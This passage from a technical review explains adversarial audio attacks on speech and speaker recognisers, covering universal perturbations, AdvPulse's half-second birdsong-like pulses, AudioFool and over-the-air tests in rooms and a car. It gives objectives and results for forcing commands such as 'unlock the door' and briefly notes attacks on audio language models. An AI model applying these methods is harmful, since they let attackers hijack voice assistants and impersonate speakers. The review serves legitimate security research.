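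The methods differed more on five classifiers of environmental sounds, such as sirens and barking dogs. Abdoli and colleagues used 1,000 training clips and 874 test clips. In untargeted attacks, the greedy method fooled each classifier on at least 90% of the training clips but on only 41% to 89% of the test clips. The penalty method fooled them on 83% to 92% of the test clips. Some of the penalty method's advantage may come from volume, since its perturbations were 2 to 6 dB louder for four of the five classifiers. For the fifth, its perturbation was 6 dB quieter and still did slightly better.

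The penalty method worked even with a single training clip, changing the label of 70% of test clips on average. That result depends on having only ten labels. Lu, Han and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on open transcription in *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, computing each perturbation from a single sentence to make a recogniser return an empty transcript. On average, these perturbations worked on only 0.7% of the sentences in one test set and 2.7% in another.

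Perturbations computed for one sound classifier often failed on the others. The penalty method's untargeted perturbations succeeded 10% to 70% of the time and its targeted ones 10% to 25%. A perturbation with no effect would score roughly 10%. Later attacks on hidden recognisers, such as *DUAP* (2026), compute the perturbation on surrogate models chosen to help it transfer.

### Forcing a chosen sentence

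An untargeted attack on open transcription can produce any wrong transcript, a different one for each clip, and can leave some of the speech intact. When Lu and colleagues repeated Neekhara and colleagues' attack, one badly garbled transcript still ended with the correct words "anything else he said". A targeted attack has to replace everything the person said with a chosen sentence, and the same sound has to do this for every clip.

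Lu and colleagues tested how far this is possible with three recogniser designs: an encoder-decoder called LAS, a transducer and a CTC recogniser. They used LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, with 281,241 training utterances and two test sets of 2,620 and 2,939 utterances. Each perturbation lasted four seconds and was either overlaid on the start of the utterance or placed before it. They let the perturbation use the full range of sample values because they wanted to know whether such perturbations exist and were not trying to hide them. An attempt counted as a success only if the transcript matched the target exactly. The table gives the success rates on the two test sets.

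| Recogniser | Added, empty transcript | Added, "thank you" | Prefix, empty transcript | Prefix, "thank you" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAS | 99.4 / 99.7% | 98.7 / 99.5% | 99.5 / 99.4% | 99.9 / 99.9% |
| Transducer | 14.7 / 19.0% | 1.9 / 2.8% | 41.2 / 47.4% | 35.7 / 37.8% |
| CTC | 3.3 / 4.8% | 0 / 0% | 1.3 / 1.0% | 0 / 0.1% |

LAS is vulnerable because its decoder selects which parts of the sound to use for each token. Lu and colleagues plotted these selections for one altered recording. The decoder used only the beginning, where the perturbation was, to produce the target and the token that ends the transcript. A perturbation used as a prefix worked even when its peak was 23 to 31 dB below that of the speech. Four seconds of silence in the same position did far less damage, raising the word error rate on one test set from 4.9% to 11.9%.

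The transducer and the CTC recogniser process the sound frame by frame, so speech after the end of the perturbation can still produce words. The added perturbation became much less successful at making the transducer output an empty transcript once an utterance was longer than four seconds. The prefix's success rate was almost the same at every length. Lu and colleagues suggest that the prefix puts the transducer's decoder into a bad state that persists through the following speech. The prefix cannot do this to a CTC recogniser, which has no such state.

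The CTC recogniser was the hardest of the three designs to control, but the untargeted attack disrupted it the most, with word error rates of 106% and 121% on the two test sets. Its resistance to control therefore does not mean that CTC recognisers are robust in general.

Longer targets were also harder. With a prefix on LAS, "to be or not to be" succeeded 67% to 72% of the time. Adding "that is the question" reduced this to 2% or less, and a 26-word sentence about Sisyphus never succeeded. Rare words had a smaller effect, as "carpe diem" succeeded 92% to 96% of the time.

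Zong and colleagues (2021) did force a CTC recogniser, a version of DeepSpeech, to output chosen phrases. According to *CommanderUAP* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the attack's first stage put no penalty on loudness and reached about 99% success with five commands. The second stage made the perturbations quieter, and average success fell to 54.21%.

Their clips were two to four seconds long, and the perturbation covered all of each clip. Many of Lu and colleagues' utterances continued after the perturbation ended. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement, though the training methods also differed. An attacker may be able to control a CTC recogniser while the perturbation is playing, but the recogniser may go back to transcribing the real words when it stops.

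Zong and colleagues treat their perturbation as a signal that the recogniser transcribes as the target phrase, and the person's speech as noise. They began with one training clip and added another each time the perturbation worked on all the current ones. At first each new clip took more computation, but after about 20 clips each took less, as expected if the signal was becoming robust to speech in general. Lu and colleagues noticed that their perturbations contained sounds like those of the target words. A targeted universal perturbation may therefore be closer to a distorted recording of the command than to the faint noise of an untargeted attack.

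Researchers have since extended targeted universal attacks to other systems. Sun and colleagues attacked Kaldi with ten commands and report average success rates of 64.6% in digital tests and 50.4% over the air. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) applies the idea to language models that accept sound.

### Why live speech is still out of reach

An attacker using a universal perturbation does not need to know what the speaker will say, but these perturbations still depend on timing. Neekhara and colleagues always started theirs at the first sample of the clip, in both training and testing, which an attacker cannot reliably do with live speech.

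A long delay leaves the first words uncovered. Even a short one changes how the recogniser divides the perturbation into frames. Lu and colleagues' recognisers use the same frames as Whisper, 400 samples long and starting 160 samples apart. Suppose the perturbation includes a five-millisecond burst planned for samples 400 to 479 of the recording. If the perturbation starts five milliseconds late, the burst arrives at samples 480 to 559.

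| Frame | Samples in the frame | Contains the burst as planned? | Contains the delayed burst? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0–399 | no | no |
| Second | 160–559 | yes | yes |
| Third | 320–719 | yes | yes |
| Fourth | 480–879 | no | yes |

The burst now affects three frames instead of two, and the delay also changes the contents of all the other frames the perturbation reaches. Sound travels about 1.7 metres in five milliseconds, so moving the loudspeaker across a room could cause this delay.

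A universal perturbation should tolerate short delays better than one made for a single recording, because training combines each part of it with many different speech sounds. But training with a fixed start always divides the perturbation into frames at the same points. Neither Neekhara and colleagues nor Abdoli and colleagues report how success changes with delay.

Lu and colleagues tested prefixes, which Liu and colleagues overlook when they say the attack must cover the entire utterance. But Lu and colleagues tested only prefixes joined directly to the start of the speech in a file.

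In *Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2020) attacked a system that identifies who is speaking, to make it mistake any of 108 people for a chosen 109th. Their perturbation is a one-second pattern that the program repeats and trims so that it fits speech of any length. With the perturbation's peak 19 dB below that of the speech, the attack succeeded 99.95% of the time in digital tests.

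An attacker could keep such a pattern playing in a room, but a person might start talking at any point in its one-second cycle. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the speech always began at the start of the pattern. Li and colleagues also object that Xie and colleagues mixed the speech and the pattern before testing. The simulated room therefore gave both the same impulse response, as if they came from one loudspeaker.

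The room matters a lot even in this easier version. When Xie and colleagues left simulated echoes out of the calculation, their success rate in a simulated room was 1.33%. Training with impulse responses from 100 positions raised it to 90.19% at 20 other positions in the same simulated room. Abdoli and colleagues left room effects out of their calculation, and they acknowledge that their perturbations "do not perform well" over the air but give no figures.

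To address the timing problem, *AudioFool* (Fakih, Kanj and colleagues, 2023) restricts the search to sounds whose spectrum stays constant over time, so a delay should change little. Li and colleagues instead train a half-second sound over random delays.

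## AdvPulse: a half-second sound that works at any moment

With AdvPulse, Li and colleagues attacked two systems that give a single label to a whole clip, using full access to the weights of both. One is the command classifier, which picks one of ten words from a second of sound. The other, X-vectors, is a speaker recogniser that uses 1.75 seconds of speech to identify which of ten known people is talking. The attacker computes a half-second sound in advance and plays it at some point during the speech to try to produce a chosen wrong label.

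### Why half a second can be enough

Both systems combine the features of all frames into one decision. X-vectors does this with a pooling layer, which summarises each feature over the whole clip. An attacker can therefore shift the summary by making large changes to a few frames.

A simplified classifier shows how much change this takes. Suppose it calculates a margin for each frame, the score for "stop" minus the score for "go", and outputs "stop" if the average margin is positive. A person says "stop", and the margin is 2 in every frame. The attacker's sound covers a fraction *p* of the frames and changes the margin there to *m*. The average is then

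$$p\,m+(1-p)\cdot 2$$

and the output flips to "go" once *m* falls below −2(1 − *p*)/*p*.

| Length of the sound in a one-second clip | Margin needed in the covered frames |
|---|---|
| 0.5 s | below −2 |
| 0.2 s | below −8 |
| 0.1 s | below −18 |

An average also ignores the order of the frames, so in this example the sound would have the same effect wherever it fell in the clip. But some real classifiers combine the frames in a fully connected layer, which has separate weights for each position. The same sound may then work at one delay and fail at another, unless the attacker has designed it to work at both.

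Li and colleagues first attacked the speaker recogniser in an easier setting, using one recording and placing the sound at a fixed position in it. A sound of about 0.16 seconds made the system mistake one speaker for another. They computed one such sound to play over the speech and another to play during a pause between words, and both worked. The one in the pause left every word intact, so the attack does not depend on drowning out the speech.

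### The objective, term by term

The objective starts from the basic attack, with a target label *t* instead of a target text. The loss ℓ is now small when the classifier gives that label a high probability, and a constant α sets the weight of the size penalty. Here δ is shorter than the clip *x*. In a command clip it has 8,000 samples out of 16,000. Let *S*<sub>τ</sub>δ be the same sound placed τ samples after the start of the clip, with silence before and after it. Li and colleagues average the loss over random delays:

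$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\ell\big(f(x+S_\tau\delta),t\big)\Big]+\alpha\lVert\delta\rVert$$

Every delay that keeps the whole sound inside the clip is equally likely, in steps of one sample. This is expectation over transformation, with a time shift as the random distortion. According to Fakih and colleagues, Gong and colleagues had already averaged over time shifts in 2019, for an attack that aimed only to cause errors.

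The attacker does not have the victim's clip, so the average also runs over a set of training clips. For a command, these are recordings of people saying that one word, and for a speaker, they are recordings of that one person.

Another penalty, γ‖δ − δ̂‖ with weight γ, makes the sound δ resemble a template δ̂ that a bystander might expect to hear. Li and colleagues used a short clip of birdsong as the template because phone notifications often sound like it. The size penalty pulls the sound toward silence and the template penalty toward birdsong, while the loss favours sounds that change the classifier's output.

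The template penalty compares the two sounds sample by sample. Li and colleagues also tried three measures based on the spectrum. Two of them reproduced the birdsong about as well, but a trial run took about 10 seconds instead of one. As evidence of a good match, the researchers present spectrograms, which show loudness by time and frequency, but they report no listening test.

For playback over the air, they added a filter, echoes and noise, as Yakura and Sakuma had done. The full objective is

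$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau,h,w}\Big[\ell\big(f(x+h*B(S_\tau\delta)+w),t\big)\Big]+\alpha\lVert\delta\rVert+\gamma\lVert\delta-\hat\delta\rVert$$

*B* is a band-pass filter that keeps frequencies from 50 to 8,000 Hz. The room impulse response *h* is one of 218 measured responses, and *w* is one of 92 recordings of background noise in rooms of different sizes. The asterisk again stands for convolution.

Li and colleagues' formula differs from Yakura and Sakuma's mainly in applying *h* only to the perturbation, rather than to the music and the perturbation together. They do this because a live speaker's voice reaches the microphone by another path. They use the speech clips as recorded, without simulating that path.

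AdvPulse's filter is also much wider than Yakura and Sakuma's 1,000 to 4,000 Hz. Its upper limit has no effect on the command clips, which contain nothing above 8,000 Hz. The lower limit has some effect, because the loudspeaker AdvPulse measured was weak below 50 Hz.

The program starts from random numbers and passes through the training clips repeatedly, adjusting the sound after each clip. Every sample of δ has to stay between −1 and 1, the range of the audio format. Cutting off values outside this range after each step can disturb the search, so the program adjusts an unrestricted list of numbers *z* and sets δ = tanh(*z*), which always lies within the range. In the published pseudocode, the program draws one random delay per pass and uses it for every clip in that pass.

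### Results in digital tests

For the digital tests, Li and colleagues left out the filter, echoes and noise. They computed a separate sound for each combination of a true label and a different target label, which makes 90 sounds for each system. They had 100 recordings of each command and used 80 for training and 20 for testing. They then added each sound to each test clip at delays from zero to half a second, one millisecond apart:

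20 clips × 500 delays × 90 pairs = 900,000 tests

The speaker clips are longer and leave room for 1,250 delays. With ten test clips per speaker, that makes 1,125,000 tests. A test counted as a success only if the system output the target label.

| | Ten commands | Ten speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the attack | 89.0% | 97.2% |
| Mean success rate | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| Lowest success rate for any pair | 86.1% | 83.2% |
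| Pairs below 90% | 4 of 90 | 6 of 90 |

These are strong results on timing. A mean failure rate of 3.2% over 500 delays is an average of 16 failed delays per clip, so the attack cannot have generally failed across any large part of the tested range. The results are weaker evidence that the attack works across different voices, because the 900,000 tests used only 200 different recordings of commands, and a sound that works at one delay will usually work a millisecond later.

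Li and colleagues also report an SNR, which compares the birdsong template with the perturbation and so doesn't measure how loud the sound is next to the speech. They say that a higher value means a closer resemblance, which makes sense only if the noise in the ratio is the difference between the two sounds. On this reading, the average of 13.7 dB for commands means that the difference had about 1/23 of the template's power, and the 8.3 dB for speakers means about 1/7. The versions prepared for playback resembled the template less, with 6.0 dB for commands and 4.7 dB for speakers, so the difference had about a quarter and a third of the template's power.

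Without a ratio to the speech, one can't compare the loudness of these sounds with that of Abdoli and colleagues' perturbations.

To see how short the sound could be, Li and colleagues varied its length from 0.1 to 0.6 seconds. The success rate rose steeply with length, as the simplified classifier above would suggest, and exceeded 90% for both systems above 0.2 seconds. This test was smaller than the main one, with 20 clips from one class for each length. The description also suggests that they computed the sound on the same clips they tested it on, which would make success easier. For the attack itself, they chose half a second to leave a margin for playback in a room.

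### What "universal" and "any moment" cover

Each AdvPulse sound is universal across recordings of one command or one speaker. A sound that turns "stop" into "go" works even when people the attacker has never heard say "stop". Li and colleagues do not report what it does to "left" or "yes", so the attacker has to guess which command is coming. Each of Abdoli and colleagues' perturbations worked across all the labels, but it always started when the clip did.

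The restriction may matter less than it seems. Li and colleagues expect training over many delays to produce "a generic acoustic feature characterizing the target class". If they are right, the sound should also push other words toward "go". They could have checked this without new training by swapping the 90 sounds among the test clips.

Guessing who will speak is often easier than guessing what they will say, for example when the attacker knows whose phone it is. But the attacker still needs recordings of that person. Li and colleagues had 47 clips of each speaker, which leaves 37 for training, or about a minute of speech, if ten were for testing.

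"Any moment" means any moment at which the whole sound falls inside the clip. A half-second sound overlaps a one-second clip if it starts anywhere from half a second before the clip begins to the moment the clip ends. The sound is complete only if it starts in the clip's first half-second, which is a third of that range. The digital tests do not cover the other two thirds, where the classifier receives only the end or the beginning of the sound. A system that listens continuously has to cut its input into clips, and the attacker does not control where the cuts fall.

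### Why the effect fades in DeepSpeech

Li and colleagues also tried short sounds on DeepSpeech, which produces open-ended transcriptions. In one example, a sound covering only the word "kitchen" in the spoken command "kitchen lights off" made DeepSpeech return "unlock the door". With longer sentences, the effect usually faded after two or three words. To make DeepSpeech transcribe "turn down the heat and start the music" as "unlock the door", they had to add two sounds at different points.

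They offer these examples as a proof of concept, give no success rates and leave reducing the dependence on timing to future work. They also argue that affecting two or three words is enough in practice, because Amazon says that the most common voice commands have two to four words. That may be true for smart speakers, but it is not for dictation or meeting notes. Using several sounds also brings back part of the timing problem, because each must play during the right part of the sentence.

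The structure of the network explains much of the fading. In the design that Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Speech*, published, the first layer looks at each frame together with five to nine frames on either side. At 50 frames a second, this extends the direct effect of a sound by 0.1 to 0.18 seconds in each direction. The second, third and fifth layers process each frame separately. Only the fourth layer can carry information further. Its forward half computes

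$$h_t=g\big(Wa_t+Uh_{t-1}+b\big)$$

where *a*<sub>t</sub> is the third layer's output for frame *t*, *h*<sub>t−1</sub> is the fourth layer's own state at the previous frame, and *W*, *U* and *b* are fixed by training. The function *g* replaces negative values with zero and caps the rest at 20. A backward half does the same from the end of the recording to the beginning, so a sound can affect earlier words as well as later ones.

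While the attacker's sound is playing, it affects *a*<sub>t</sub> directly. Once it stops, *a*<sub>t</sub> reflects clean speech again, and the disturbance remains only in the state *h*<sub>t−1</sub>. At every frame, the disturbance passes through *U* again and the network adds new evidence of the real words. If 95% of the disturbance remained after each frame, only about 8% would be left after 50 frames, or one second, in which a person says two or three words.

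The CTC rule adds to the difficulty, as Guo, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-Loop Adversarial Audio Spectrogram Patch Attack on Speech Recognition*, point out. If the sound affects only the first *K* frames, each alignment's product of probabilities has two parts:

$$P(\text{text}\mid\text{sound})=\sum_{\text{alignments}}\ \prod_{i\le K}P(\text{symbol}_i)\prod_{i>K}P(\text{symbol}_i)$$

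The attacker can raise the first part but can hardly raise the second. Suppose an alignment of the target needs three letters in later frames, and the network gives each of them a probability of 0.01. The second part is then at most one in a million, however high the first part is. A target short enough to fit into the first *K* frames has the same problem, because the network would have to output a blank for every later frame, and those frames contain speech.

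Guo and colleagues tested this with a half-second perturbation at the start of "close the window and curtains". They wanted the transcript "open the door", but 500 rounds of optimisation produced only "open curtains". They then changed the target to "open the door window and curtains", which keeps the end of the real sentence. The optimisation no longer had to override the later frames, and "open the door" appeared within 300 rounds. A sound can therefore affect the transcription of speech somewhat beyond its own length, but in this version the attacker has to know the sentence in advance, and part of it remains in the transcript.

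To remove the remaining words, Guo and colleagues added a series of very short noises that make the recogniser output blanks. They report a 100% success rate for the complete attack, both in digital tests and over the air. However, a single short sound is no longer enough, because the attacker must keep making noise for as long as the person keeps talking.

Liu and colleagues also think CTC confines the effect of a short sound to its own part of the recording. Their 2026 attack on open transcription keeps AdvPulse's penalty for straying from an everyday sound and its training with random timing. They vary the timing by inserting up to two seconds of silence on each side of the sound. But they place the sound before the speech instead of on top of it, so it doesn't have to hit an utterance already in progress.

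### Random offsets for a prepared recording

A different kind of delay can make an attack fail even when the speech and the perturbation are aligned with each other. In *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples*, Dörr, Markert and colleagues (2020) used Carlini and Wagner's method to compute four adversarial examples, each a spoken sentence that DeepSpeech transcribed as a different sentence. They then added up to 800 samples of silence (a twentieth of a second) to the start of each finished recording.

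The transcripts matched the targets exactly without the silence but were up to 30 character edits away with it. DeepSpeech starts a new frame every 320 samples, so a shift of 320 or 640 samples leaves the recording divided as before, while other shifts divide it differently. The perturbations had become fitted to one division. Qin and colleagues' examples for Lingvo showed a similar pattern with a period of 512 samples, that system's frame spacing. The examples they had made mainly to survive simulated rooms were much less sensitive to the shift than those they had also tried to hide.

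The remedy is to change the division at every step of the optimisation. Dörr and colleagues' program draws a whole number *R* from 1 to 320 and gives the recogniser

$$\big[\,320-R\ \text{zeros},\;\; x+\delta,\;\; R\ \text{zeros}\,\big]$$

It calculates how the loss would change with each sample, discards the result for the zeros and adjusts δ. The expected number of different offsets after *N* steps is

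$$320\left(1-\left(\tfrac{319}{320}\right)^{N}\right)$$

which is 306 of the 320 for *N* = 1,000. A program that runs for a thousand steps therefore tries nearly all of them.

By the same reasoning, AdvPulse has to rely more on neighbouring delays being alike. A half-second sound has 8,001 possible starting points in a one-second command clip. If each pass picked one delay at random, 1,000 passes would try only about 940 of them.

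Dörr and colleagues tested four retrained spoken examples digitally. Three gave the exact target at every offset, and the fourth was never more than one character off. A fifth example, with music as the carrier, also worked at every offset. In a harder test, they played the four spoken examples through a loudspeaker 10 cm from the microphone. The table shows the average number of character edits between transcript and target over 20 recordings.

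| Characters in the target | Edits without random offsets | Edits with random offsets |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 28.0 | 17.6 |
| 51 | 35.3 | 29.6 |
| 22 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| 50 | 30.3 | 24.7 |

Random offsets brought three of the transcripts closer to the target and made almost no difference to the fourth. All four were still far from the target, as expected, because the training included no echoes. DeepSpeech also transcribed the original sentences poorly in this set-up, with 15 to 24 edits each, so the test may understate how well the perturbations survived.

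In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) combined random offsets with simulated rooms to attack wav2vec 2.0, a newer recogniser, using a perturbation computed for one recording. When the training included random silence at both ends, the recogniser returned the exact target in four of ten plays, compared with one of ten without the silence. A difference that small could easily be chance, though the word error rate against the target was also lower with the silence, at 9% compared with 24%. Leaving out the simulated rooms weakened the attack more, with no successes and a word error rate of 87%.

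Random offsets of this kind do not make an attack suitable for live speech, because they move the speech and the perturbation together, and each perturbation is still made for one recording. AdvPulse instead moves the perturbation relative to the speech. It does so in steps of one sample, which also varies how the frames divide the sound and so addresses the problem Dörr and colleagues described.

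### AudioFool: a sound with a constant spectrum

AdvPulse learns to tolerate delays from examples. With AudioFool, Fakih and colleagues tried to build the tolerance into the sound itself. They search only among sounds that repeat a short pattern over and over, so their spectrum stays the same from one moment to the next. The attacker chooses a strength *z*<sub>k</sub> for each frequency, and an inverse Fourier transform turns the strengths into a pattern of *N* samples. Apart from a scaling constant, the pattern is

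$$\delta_z[s]=\sum_k z_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k s}{N}\right)$$

The program repeats a sound of *N* samples until it fills the clip. A delay changes the phase of each frequency component (its position in its cycle) but not its strength, and a delay of exactly *N* samples changes nothing. A smaller *N* therefore makes the sound less sensitive to timing but leaves the attacker fewer component strengths to choose. Fakih and colleagues chose *N* so that the sound would tolerate shifts of up to 30 milliseconds, about the time sound takes to travel 10 metres.

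The tolerance is only approximate once speech is present. If *X* is the speech at one frequency and *D* the perturbation, their combined power is

$$|X+D|^2=|X|^2+|D|^2+2|X||D|\cos\varphi$$

where φ is the difference in phase, which a delay changes. Suppose the perturbation has a tenth of the speech's power at that frequency. The combined power can then be anywhere from 47% to 173% of the speech's. A recogniser that works from the spectrum will therefore still receive somewhat different features at different delays.

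The attack is untargeted and aims only at denial of service, meaning that a device stops understanding its user. The objective is to minimise the share of clips whose label stays the same, within a limit on power:

$$\min_z\ P_x\big[C(x)=C(x+\delta_z)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta_z\rVert^2\le\varepsilon$$

where *C*(*x*) is the classifier's label for *x*. The program uses a greedy method related to Neekhara and colleagues'. It takes a batch of clips that the current sound does not yet fool, finds a small change that fools each one, and adds the average of these changes. It then scales the sound down if it exceeds the power limit.

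Fakih and colleagues attacked two classifiers with 36 labels (35 spoken words and background noise), using one-second clips. AudioNet takes the raw samples as input, while SpecCRNN takes spectral features and has a recurrent layer. For comparison, they ran the same method on ordinary waveforms, without requiring a constant spectrum. The table shows how often the label changed.

| Classifier used to compute the sound | Classifier tested | Ordinary waveform | Constant spectrum |
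|---|---|---|---|
| AudioNet | AudioNet | 73% | 95.7% |
| SpecCRNN | AudioNet | 78% | 95.4% |
| SpecCRNN | SpecCRNN | 74% | 53% |
| AudioNet | SpecCRNN | 60% | 51% |

In these figures, the restriction helped a great deal against AudioNet but hurt against SpecCRNN, so it is hard to see why Fakih and colleagues call the performance on the two classifiers "largely similar". The theory might suggest the opposite pattern, since SpecCRNN, not AudioNet, works from the spectrum. This may be because SpecCRNN's recurrent layer has learned to discount steady background sound, but Fakih and colleagues did not test this.

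In a test with 100 sounds of each kind, the constant-spectrum sounds were on average less sensitive to shifts than the ordinary ones. They also had an advantage against AudioNet of up to 20.2 percentage points in digital tests and 12.7 over the air at moderate volumes, when the speech was 4 to 15 dB stronger than the perturbation. For the over-the-air tests, Fakih and colleagues played speech from a laptop to a tablet, and the attack from separate loudspeakers, in a quiet residential area and a busy university common room. They had first retrained the classifiers on recordings made this way, so that the drop in accuracy would come from the attack and not from the playback.

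A constant sound plays throughout the speech, so it doesn't have to start at a particular moment. But bystanders have more time to notice it than they would a half-second chirp, and a defender has more time to filter it out. The sounds had peaks near 500 and 1,000 Hz, and Fakih and colleagues acknowledge that a filter tuned to such peaks might work against them. The method is also poorly suited to forcing a chosen sentence, because that requires different sounds in a particular order and a constant sound doesn't change.

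## AdvPulse tested in offices, a flat and a moving car

In the digital tests of AdvPulse, a computer mixed each half-second sound, or pulse, into a speech file. Li and colleagues then played the pulses through loudspeakers in an office, a bedroom and a car while the speech came from a separate source. The echoes and noise used to compute the pulses came from public collections, so the pulses were made without information about these places. Li and colleagues also chose the pairs of true and target labels at random, whereas Yakura and Sakuma had picked the sounds that worked best in their test room.

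### Two loudspeakers in an office and a bedroom

The indoor tests used recorded speech, which made them easier to control and repeat. A participant held a loudspeaker that played clips not used in training. A second loudspeaker of the same model played the pulse, and a conference microphone picked up both. The speech was at about 60 dB and the pulse at 50 to 55 dB, roughly the volume of a phone notification.

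| Place | Speech to microphone | Pulse to microphone | Background noise | Success, speaker recogniser | Success, command classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, neighbouring desks | 2.6 m | 2.7 m | 41.0 dB | 82.7% | 91.1% |
| Office, opposite sides | 3.0 m | 2.6 m | 41.0 dB | 92.4% | 92.0% |
| Bedroom of a flat | 1.6 m | 2.7 m | 38.8 dB | 92.9% | 86.7% |

Each percentage comes from 225 recordings. Li and colleagues drew five pairs of labels, took three test clips for each pair and played the pulse 15 times over each clip, at delays they did not control. As in the digital tests, an attack succeeded only if the system output the attacker's chosen label. The success rate averaged 89.3% for the speaker recogniser and 89.9% for the command classifier, about seven percentage points below the digital results.

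These sound levels also show how loud the pulse was relative to speech, which the published SNRs do not, because they compare the pulse with its birdsong template. The pulse was 5 to 10 dB quieter than the speech, while Abdoli and colleagues' perturbations for a command classifier were 27 to 29 dB quieter. AdvPulse's sound is shorter than theirs but much louder relative to the speech while it plays.

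### In the car

In a 2013 Honda Civic, the pulse came from the car's loudspeakers at 55 to 60 dB, about as loud as a radio. A portable loudspeaker at the driver's position played the speech, and an iPhone recorded both sounds. Li and colleagues used five clips for each percentage and played the pulse ten times over each clip.

| State of the car | Average noise | Success, speaker recogniser | Success, command classifier |
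|---|---|---|---|
| Engine off | 35.9 dB | 96% | 100% |
| Idling | 42.8 dB | 96% | 98% |
| Driving at 30 to 40 mph | 64.7 dB | 74% | 78% |

The attack failed in 5 of 200 recordings with the car parked and in 24 of 100 on the road. Li and colleagues drew new pairs of labels for each state, so part of the difference may come from the pairs. But success fell so much in both systems that the noise is probably the main cause.

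The paper's introduction gives overall attack success rates of 89.2% against the speaker recogniser and 90.3% against the command classifier. These match the pooled results of all the indoor and car recordings. Only 50 of the 825 recordings behind each figure come from the moving car, so the overall rates are weak evidence of how well the attack works there.

### Four people speaking

To test the attack on live speech, Li and colleagues put the command classifier into an app on a Google Pixel phone and recruited two men and two women. Each person said three commands ten times without the attack, and the app recognised over 95% of the attempts. They then repeated the commands ten times while a nearby laptop played the pulse, and ten more times while a loudspeaker one metre away played it.

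4 people × 3 commands × 10 repetitions × 2 devices = 240 attempts

The attack failed three times and succeeded in 98.7% of trials. This success rate is higher than the rate with recorded speech, probably because the source of the pulse was closer to the phone. The difference does not show that live voices are easier to attack.

Li and colleagues say that the pulse was "playing in the background" but not how often. If it repeated every second or so, it was likely to overlap a word by chance. The attacker also had the right pulse, since each one is made for a particular command. The test therefore shows that a pulse can work on a live voice when the attacker has guessed the command correctly.

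Li and colleagues left the speaker recogniser out of the live test because, they explain, it depends strictly on who is speaking and they lacked training data. This omission matters because one of their proposed targets is telephone banking, where a system checks the caller's voice. None of their tests included a telephone line either.

*Attack on practical speaker verification system using universal adversarial perturbations* (2021) fills part of that gap. In its physical test, the attacker spoke to a system that checks a claimed identity while a loudspeaker played a universal perturbation. The attack succeeded every time when the attacker and the person they impersonated were of the same sex. But an attacker who does the talking can choose the words and start the sound at the right moment, which AdvPulse's attacker cannot do.

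### Loudness, distance and noise at the phone

In two further tests with live speech, Li and colleagues put a sound level meter beside the phone. One participant said five commands ten times each for every setting, so each success rate comes from 50 attempts.

In the first test, the loudspeaker stayed at one metre while its volume varied. The attack succeeded 64% of the time with the pulse at 45 dB, 94% at 50 dB, and 100% at 55 and 60 dB. In the second test, the volume stayed fixed while the loudspeaker's distance increased. The success rate was 100% at 1 and 1.5 metres, 68% at 4.5 metres, and 62% at 5 metres, where the measured sound level was 48.4 dB.

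Distance changes two things at once. In open air, moving from one metre to five lowers the level of a sound by

$$20\log_{10}5\approx 14\ \text{dB}$$

Indoors the drop is smaller because reflections from the walls and ceiling add to the sound, but those reflections also make up a growing share of what the phone receives. The background noise stays the same, so the pulse drops closer to the noise level.

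The next table compares the pulse with the voice and with the background, using the middle of each range that Li and colleagues report.

| Test | Pulse | Voice | Background | Pulse relative to voice | Pulse relative to background | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m, lowest volume | 45 dB | 61 dB | 42 dB | −16 dB | +3 dB | 64% |
| 1 m | 50 dB | 61 dB | 42 dB | −11 dB | +8 dB | 94% |
| 1 m | 55 dB | 61 dB | 42 dB | −6 dB | +13 dB | 100% |
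| 1 m, highest volume | 60 dB | 61 dB | 42 dB | −1 dB | +18 dB | 100% |
| 5 m | 48.4 dB | 76 dB | 46 dB | −28 dB | +2 dB | 62% |

The two weakest results have nearly the same success rate, though the pulse was 16 dB below the voice in one and 28 dB below it in the other. In both, the pulse was barely louder than the background noise. Success in these tests therefore seems to depend more on how loud the pulse is relative to the noise than on how loud it is relative to the voice.

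A meter picks up the background along with the pulse. If Li and colleagues did not correct for this, the pulse by itself was quieter than the table suggests. At five metres it would have been at

$$10\log_{10}\left(10^{4.84}-10^{4.6}\right)\approx 44.7\ \text{dB}$$

which is slightly below the 46 dB background. The same correction turns the 45 dB pulse of the loudness test into one of about 42 dB, equal to its background. The exact values are uncertain, since a meter may also respond too slowly to register a half-second sound in full. But on either reading, the attack still worked more than half the time when the pulse was about as loud as the noise.

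The echoes may have mattered less than the falling volume. The loudness test alone suggests that a pulse at 48.4 dB should succeed about 84% of the time, but at five metres it succeeded only 62% of the time. Echoes could explain the shortfall, but so could the louder background or voice. To isolate the echoes, Li and colleagues would have had to turn up the loudspeaker as they moved it away, keeping the level at the phone constant. An attacker can do the same, but people near the loudspeaker will then hear a much louder sound than the phone receives.

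The results from the moving car do not fit the pattern, because the pulse still succeeded about three times in four when it was 5 to 10 dB below the noise. A likely reason is that engine and road noise is strongest at low frequencies, while a pulse shaped like birdsong has much of its energy at higher ones. Overall decibel levels do not show this difference. Li and colleagues did not test a room with 65 dB of conversation, but it could be harder for the attack than a car with 65 dB of road noise, because conversation overlaps more with the frequencies of the pulse.

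Guo and colleagues made similar measurements for their own attack on open transcription, with the attacker's phone one metre from a person speaking at 55 dB. They tried to force the transcription "open the door" ten times at each volume. In a room with 43.5 dB of background noise, the attack succeeded twice when it was quieter than the background, four times at 45 dB, and eight times at 10 dB above the background. Results on a street and in a dining hall were similar.

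In another test, Guo and colleagues played the speech through a loudspeaker and varied the volume of both the speech and the attack. The attack always worked when it was as loud as the speech and never when it was 20 dB quieter. AdvPulse still worked when it was 28 dB quieter than the speech, probably because it only had to change one label out of ten, while Guo and colleagues had to suppress a whole sentence. Their attack's success rate also fell to 40% when it and the speech were both very loud.

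### Fifteen plays of the same clip

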